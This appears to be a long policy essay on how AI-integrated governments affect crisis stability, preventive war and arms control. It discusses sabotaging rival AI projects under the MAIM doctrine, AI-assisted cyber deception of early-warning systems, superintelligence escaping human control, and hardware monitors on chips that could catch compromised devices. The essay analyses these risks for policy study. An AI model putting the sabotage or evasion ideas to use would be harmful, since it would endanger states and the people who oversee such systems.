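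An AI-powered state has a further problem because it is meant to connect the civil and military systems that the ICRC wants to keep apart. If customs records help the navy decide which ships to stop, an enemy could argue that the customs ministry's servers contribute to military action, wherever they are. The Pentagon's legal manual says that such a contribution need not be direct, while a study group of the International Law Association requires a close link to the fighting. If the ministry sent the navy a daily copy of its records, an enemy would gain less by bombing the servers, but the navy's information could be up to a day old.

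### Three events that look like one plan

Suppose a state has connected its ministries, and three things happen in the same week. The treasury's software freezes the accounts of a rival's shipping company under an ordinary fraud rule. A faulty update cuts several army headquarters off from the network. An armoured brigade leaves for its yearly exercise two days early because the system found spare railway wagons. These events are unrelated, but to the rival they could look like a government seizing assets, keeping radio silence and moving troops to the border.

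The rival should be more alarmed if the three events rarely coincide in peacetime. Suppose real preparations for war begin in one week out of 10,000 and always produce all three events.

| What the rival believes about the state | How often all three signs appear in peacetime | Chance that they mean war |
|---|---|---|
| **Its ministries act separately, and each sign appears one week in ten** | 1 week in 1,000 | 9% |
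| **Its AI coordinates everything, so accidents rarely coincide** | 1 week in 10,000 | 50% |
| **Its AI often produces all three signs from one harmless cause** | 1 week in 100 | 1% |

Integration is therefore most alarming when a rival overestimates the system's control. Governments may encourage this mistake by boasting of perfect coordination to deter their enemies. They will then find it harder to convince those enemies that a freeze and a troop movement were a coincidence.

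In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers looked for signs of war across civil and military life in an operation called RYAN. In Western capitals, they watched for lights burning late in government offices and unusual activity at blood banks. When NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983, in an exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put some aircraft on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger. AI could watch many more signs than those officers could, but it would also pick up more coincidences. If it watches 1,000 unrelated signs that each appear one day in a hundred, about ten will appear on an ordinary day.

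States can reduce the risk of being misread by announcing what they are doing. European states agreed in the Vienna Document to announce large military exercises at least 42 days ahead. A state that has joined its civil and military systems could also explain its civil actions, for example by publishing the legal grounds for a bank freeze on the day it happens. Disclosing a network fault is harder, because an enemy would also learn that the army's headquarters are out of contact.

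### Catalytic war

A third party could also create misleading signals on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) revives the Cold War idea that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Strategists called such a war "catalytic" because a catalyst starts a chemical reaction and is unchanged by it. Johnson extends the idea to any outsider, including a group without nuclear weapons.

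Johnson opens with a 2016 case in which a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan has nuclear weapons too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. A more capable deceiver could use AI to break into a state's early-warning satellites and radars, or flood its leaders with false information during a crisis. Johnson expects such deception to work because people who face too much information and unfamiliar technology tend to rely on quick intuition. He accepts that breaking into warning systems was probably beyond less sophisticated groups in 2021, but expects AI to make it easier.

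Recent developments lend some support to Johnson on that point. The ICRC says that some AI tools can now carry out complex tasks at every stage of a cyberattack, from finding a weakness to exploiting it, and that civilian hackers are also using AI. Experts have counted dozens of civilian hacker groups taking part in wars between states since 2022.

After breaking in, however, the deceiver must sustain the lie until a leader acts on it, and the victim can telephone its rival, ask an ally or check its own satellite pictures. The Pakistani minister only had to type a message, whereas a launch order requires many people to believe the lie. Both states would also have reason to attack the deceiver if they discovered the trick. Nobody has yet started a nuclear war this way. A limited clash, such as an air raid on the wrong country's base, seems much more likely because fewer people need to be fooled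 and they have less time to check.

Integration could make a forged report easier to spread. If four ministries check a report independently and each would notice a forgery half the time, the chance that all four miss it is about 6 percent. If one shared system checks it for all of them and is no better than a single ministry, the chance is 50 percent. A state can recover much of this protection by letting the shared system distribute a report but requiring two agencies to confirm it from their own sources before anyone acts on it. The ICRC also wants governments to stop hackers on their territory from breaking the laws of war, which would leave fewer outsiders able to attempt such a deception.

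### When one failure reaches every ministry

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate sites that are meant to back one another up. The strikes in March disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and a second Bahraini zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS said in September it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones. AWS's publications suggest that Bahrain had moved about 85 percent of its government data to that region since 2019, DefenseScoop reported. It is not public how much of this the government lost, and most customers had already moved elsewhere, but a state had put most of its records with one company, in a region that a few attacks could destroy.

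Backup zones protect well against accidents but badly against an enemy who can attack them all at once. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a war in which the enemy bombs all three, that chance rises to about 1 in 100.

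Copies stored further away help much more. AWS said that most customers restored their work in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). But many government agencies, banks and hospitals could not legally move their data abroad, as Christian explains, and had to wait. Estonia avoids this problem with a "data embassy", which holds copies of state records on servers in another country.

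A state that does the same has to pay for a second set of machines and accept slower connections. It also depends on undersea cables, 17 of which pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. The host country takes a risk too. UNIDIR warns that an enemy might strike data centres in neutral states to cut off its opponent's computing.

Backups copy any mistakes in the data, so to fix them a state needs older versions of its records and a source that doesn't get its data from the same system. Backups also don't help when a government loses access to a model, as when American civil departments had to stop using Claude within days. A government that used one model to draft sanctions, match ships and answer the public would lose all three services at once, so it needs a second model that its staff have already tested on the same work.

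As a last resort, people can do the work by hand, but they can usually replace only a small part of an automated service. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that after the March strikes, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank told customers with urgent business to visit a branch. This was little help to workers who rely on their phones to get their wages and send money home. If a treasury's AI agents approve 10,000 payments a day and a clerk can approve 40, replacing the agents fully would take 250 clerks. Twenty-five clerks could handle the most urgent tenth if someone had identified those payments in advance and kept a list outside the failed system.

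Few governments are ready to make such plans. RUSI finds that most do not know in detail which essential services depend on which cloud companies, or where those companies' data centers are. They could find out by switching off one supplier for a few hours in peacetime, after a warning, and seeing which services stop.

### Could integration calm a crisis?

Supporters of integration can argue that separate ministries are dangerous too. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the American air force test-fired a long-range missile from California because the test was already scheduled. The next day, an American U-2 spy plane on a routine mission near the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace. President Kennedy had not intended either event as a signal. A system with access to every department's plans might have flagged the test and the flight so that he could decide whether to postpone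 them. It could also have held back the armoured brigade's train in the earlier example until the network was working again.

Integration could also give leaders more choices. Armed forces keep detailed war plans ready, while an offer that combines trade, money and a diplomatic concession may take several ministries weeks to prepare. In the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders argued for days before choosing a naval blockade over air strikes, and the final settlement included a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. If AI can work out the cost and likely effect of a combined offer within hours, leaders can consider it alongside military options.

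History is good evidence that mixed signals are dangerous and that time to find alternatives helps, but much weaker evidence that AI would provide clearer signals or more time. The experiments by Paliskara and colleagues offer some indirect support, since a single coordinator often did better than separate agents, but they did not involve trying to avoid a war. In RAND's wargames, by contrast, fear of a rival's AI could make players escalate. A better test would give several teams the same crisis, connect the ministries in only half of them, and ask the people playing the rival what they thought each team was about to do.

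Having more non-military options might also lead governments to use them more often. Suppose a bank freeze has a 2 percent chance of provoking a clash and an air strike has a 30 percent chance. If a cabinet orders 20 freezes because each takes only ten minutes, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one clash is 33 percent, slightly higher than for a single air strike.

Consistent messages will calm a rival only if it believes them. A government planning a surprise attack could use the same system to keep its diplomats friendly, its banks open and its troops in their barracks until the last few hours. Its rival would know this, and might find normal activity as worrying as visible preparations for war.

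## Would rivals attack before the system was complete?

A government that fears a rival's finished system could attack while the rival is still connecting its ministries and forces. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, rather than a pre-emptive one, meant to stop an attack that seems imminent. Israel attacked preventively in 1981, when it bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq before Iraq could use it to make weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

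### Why a rising state's promises may fail

War kills people and wastes money, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer to divide whatever is in dispute. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why governments may fight anyway. They hide or exaggerate their strength, so they may disagree about who would win. They may also be unable to make promises the other side can trust, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

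A shift in power creates such a problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know that nothing would enforce the promise once the rising state was dominant. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) concludes that if the shift is large and fast enough, the rising state will certainly want to break its promise. The declining state therefore uses its power "while it still has the chance".

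Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future power, such as the one over Czechoslovakia in 1938, when the Munich agreement gave Germany the country's border defences. Advanced chips pose a similar problem, because selling them to calm a rival also makes that rival stronger.

A simple condition shows when a declining state does better by fighting now. Let everything at stake be worth 1. The state's chance of winning a war is d now and d′ next year, its cost of war is c, and δ is the weight it gives to all the years after this one. Prevention pays when:

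d − c > (1 − δ) + δ·max(0, d′ − c)

The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the most the rising state can offer for peace. It can hand over everything at stake this year, which is worth 1 − δ. From next year it will concede only what the declining state could gain by fighting then, which is d′ − c, or nothing if d′ is less than c.

If a state's chance of winning a war is 0.6 now (d) and 0.3 later (d′), the cost of war (c) is 0.1, and δ is 0.95, fighting now is worth 0.5 and peace 0.24, so the state attacks. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war to 0.6, fighting is worth 0 and peace 0.05, so the state waits. With these chances of winning, attacking now is no better than waiting once the cost reaches 0.55.

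The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If war lowers the state's payoff by only 0.1 but its chance of winning falls by 2 points a year, fighting now is worth 0.5 and peace is worth about 0.51. The state could therefore lose the same 30 points over 15 years without ever having a good reason to attack.

The condition assumes that leaders know all these numbers and care only about average results, and that a war settles the matter for good. Real leaders have to guess, and an air raid that delays a rival's project by two years is worth much less than a lasting victory. Political Violence at a Glance discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who add that large and rapid shifts in power usually come from a decision to arm. A rival that can see the build-up may be able to deter it with a threat, so the danger is greatest when the rival cannot see the build-up clearly.

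### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes such a threat for AI. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect that the only state to have it could quickly develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents. To prevent this, the rivals would hack the AI project's computers or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. If every state expected such a response, none would try to dominate the others through AI.

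The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to act first. They believe states are already drifting towards this situation, and they want to make it safer. They propose that states discuss which projects they could not tolerate, start with mild sabotage and let one another inspect data centres.

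Rivals may be more willing to use sabotage than war to prevent the system's completion, because sabotage can bring them much smaller losses. A state that would never accept a loss of 0.6 from war might accept a loss of 0.1 from a cyberattack, as long as the victim did not respond by going to war.

Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can track chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less than its American rivals. A state that judged progress by chips and data centres could overlook a breakthrough, or sabotage a rival that was only building a national cloud service. Spying can also make matters worse, because people who monitor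 a laboratory may steal its secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They are right, but their plan needs better visibility than a purely defensive one does, because a state that only protects its own systems has less need to know exactly how far its rival has got.

The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, lists a clearly communicated red line among the conditions for deterrence. Wildeford finds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the clear line that nuclear deterrence has. The leading state could expand its computing power gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

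Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threat by shutting down the power grid. But a power grid failure is obvious within seconds, whereas laboratories hand over research to AI gradually, so governments could argue for months about whether a rival had crossed the line.

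Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced models need data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They are probably right about training, at least for now. But an AI-powered state uses most of its computing power to run finished models, and can spread that work over many ordinary data centres.

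The most serious objection concerns escalation. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. They also questioned whether MAIM would deter anyone, since a government would lose its project whether it gave the project up or a rival destroyed it, and so may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would at least push governments towards less alarming methods, and that mild sabotage would leave time to negotiate. Negotiation would be possible only if the victim took the first cyberattack as a warning rather than the start of a larger attack.

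In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the researcher Oscar Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These are one person's judgements, and errors of up to 10 points in each would put the result anywhere from 15 to 39 percent.

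### A sudden shift or a slow one?

Much of this dispute depends on how fast AI would shift power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead would grow until no other state could catch up. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of today's human work without letting one state overpower the rest. A third group thinks humanity would lose control of superintelligence, in which case no state would win.

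The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers historical evidence that the shift would be slow. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy matters more to a state's rise than inventing it first. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained many more ordinary engineers, spread machine tools across its industries and became the leading economy. In the late twentieth century Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms used computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States. Each of these changes took decades.

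AI could spread faster than machine tools did, because it doesn't need a new factory in every town and can do some of the engineering that slowed earlier technologies. Maven, the American targeting platform, spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, but that was eight years after the project began. Ministries have to agree on data, laws and authority for each link between them, one at a time, so an AI-powered state is unlikely to appear within a year, even if the models it uses improve suddenly.

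Thirty years after describing the commitment problem, James Fearon reached a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND and Perry World House, he argues that AGI does not justify intensive arms racing or a preventive attack. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, exercises and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. More importantly, he expects nuclear forces to stay survivable. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A declining nuclear power can therefore tolerate a larger loss of power than the condition above suggests, because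 a stronger rival still could not safely conquer it.

Leaders act on what they believe, though, and they may believe that the shift is sudden, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection. Even if a disarming first strike with AGI is technically impossible, a government could still attack because it fears that its rival is close to being able to launch one.

Other beliefs make an attack less likely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, or hesitate to fight a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. But the paper notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and predicts that leaders would be more willing to take such a risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that states with weak AI programmes,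 such as Russia, might turn to war if they could neither sabotage nor steal their rivals' best models.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examined three ways the pressure could lead to war and judged the overall probability to be low. It found war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The condition suggests one reason, which is that a state with a monopoly might have a 90 percent chance of winning now and only 50 percent once its rival catches up. Even if the losses from war are 0.6, fighting is then worth 0.3 and peace 0.05. The state most likely to attack may therefore be the one that finishes first and sees others close behind.

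### An arms race built on announcements

Arms-race stability is hard to achieve when each side knows the other mainly through speeches, budgets and strategy papers. Two governments that want only to match each other's AI spending can still escalate if each overstates its own by a fifth. If the first spends $100 billion and claims $120 billion, the second spends $120 billion and claims $144 billion. After four such responses, the latest budget is $207 billion.

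Public statements about AI-powered states could easily have this effect. A Chinese planner who takes the American promise of an "AI-first" force literally will picture something far more complete than Maven. An American planner may make the same mistake about China's targets for AI agents and devices. Governments boast to deter enemies and attract investors, but they also have a reason to understate their progress if they fear sabotage. A rival therefore cannot be sure whether a claim overstates or understates that progress.

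In RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, people playing American officials heard intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. The players emphasised finding out what was happening, at home as well as abroad. That is mildly encouraging, but real officials, under pressure from a legislature and the press, might find it harder to wait for better information.

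Experts disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the main danger, and that a quicker and more open race could give states a shared view of the risks. Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Brundage seems closer to the truth, because Kreps's case depends on openness, which becomes less likely as the stakes rise. A state may also gain little by hurrying. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

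### Making promises believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States lower the risk of preventive war by showing rivals that it would not trample them if AI gave it the power to. The paper argues that a modest increase in rivals' confidence might be enough, and the condition supports this. In the first example, with a cost of 0.1, the declining state expected to be left with 0.2 in later years. If its rival promises 0.6 instead, peace is the better choice as long as the declining state thinks the rival is at least 68 percent likely to keep its word.

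Reaching 68 percent may still be difficult. Delaney finds it hard to imagine what America could do now that would bind it after it became dominant. He raises the possibility of writing the promise into the AI. Its instructions would forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He thinks Washington may be unwilling to accept such a strict limit. Beijing would also need proof that the AI in use had the rule.

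Mazarr prefers a plan that depends less on trust. The United States and China would pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would hide, disperse and defend its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, whatever course the technology takes. Protecting data centres in this way conflicts directly with MAIM, under which heavy protection counts as a sign that a state is trying to dominate. Protection would be alarming if a hidden project could produce overwhelming weapons within months. An AI-powered state would probably gain its advantages more slowly, so Mazarr's plan suits it better than MAIM does.

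Hardware could help states check one another's promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that carry a second processor to monitor them. This processor could prove what the chip had done and enforce limits on its use, such as a ban on certain kinds of training. Countries that distrust each other could each supply one monitoring processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would watch production, track the chips and test random samples.

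Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors test one chip in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 compromised chips has a 63 percent chance of being caught. By the same formula, the chance is 99 percent for 5,000 chips but only 10 percent for 100. The method would work much better against a secret training project, which needs many chips, than against small-scale cheating such as smuggling out a powerful model, which might take only one compromised device. Governments would also have to deal with all the powerful chips that lack the extra processor.

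Nuclear missiles are easier to inspect than AI systems. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount how experts told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. They point out that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system is dangerous.

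Another problem, according to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is that military and civilian AI are often identical. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military systems to carry watermarks or use distinct hardware. An AI-powered state could hardly comply, since its purpose is to join military and civilian systems. Chip monitoring would not solve this either. It might reveal that a government had trained a new model, but probably not that its customs office had begun sending records to the navy.

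### The agreements of 2026

Shared dangers may lead rivals to cooperate even where promises of restraint do not. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race with game theory and finds that risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. The agreements and appeals of 2026 deal mostly with such risks.

In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global framework, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

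| Measure | Who takes part | What it contains | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China agreement, September** | The United States and China | A dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents | No means of enforcement or verification |
| **Paris Call, 9 November** | Six countries, including France and Canada; ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common limits on risk |
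| **UN appeal, 23 November** | Nobody yet | A request for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight | Nothing, unless states agree to one |

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, so it leaves out the two states with the most to fear from each other's AI. Its signatories do include American companies whose models the Pentagon has used. None of the three measures limits how far a state may connect its armed forces to its civil ministries, or forbids attacking a rival that does so.

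Alerts about incidents could still prevent some mistakes. If an AI agent from one country broke into another's payment system by accident, a quick warning might stop the victim from treating it as sabotage. Signers of the Paris Call could use it to share such warnings, but Washington and Beijing would have to rely on their own channel.
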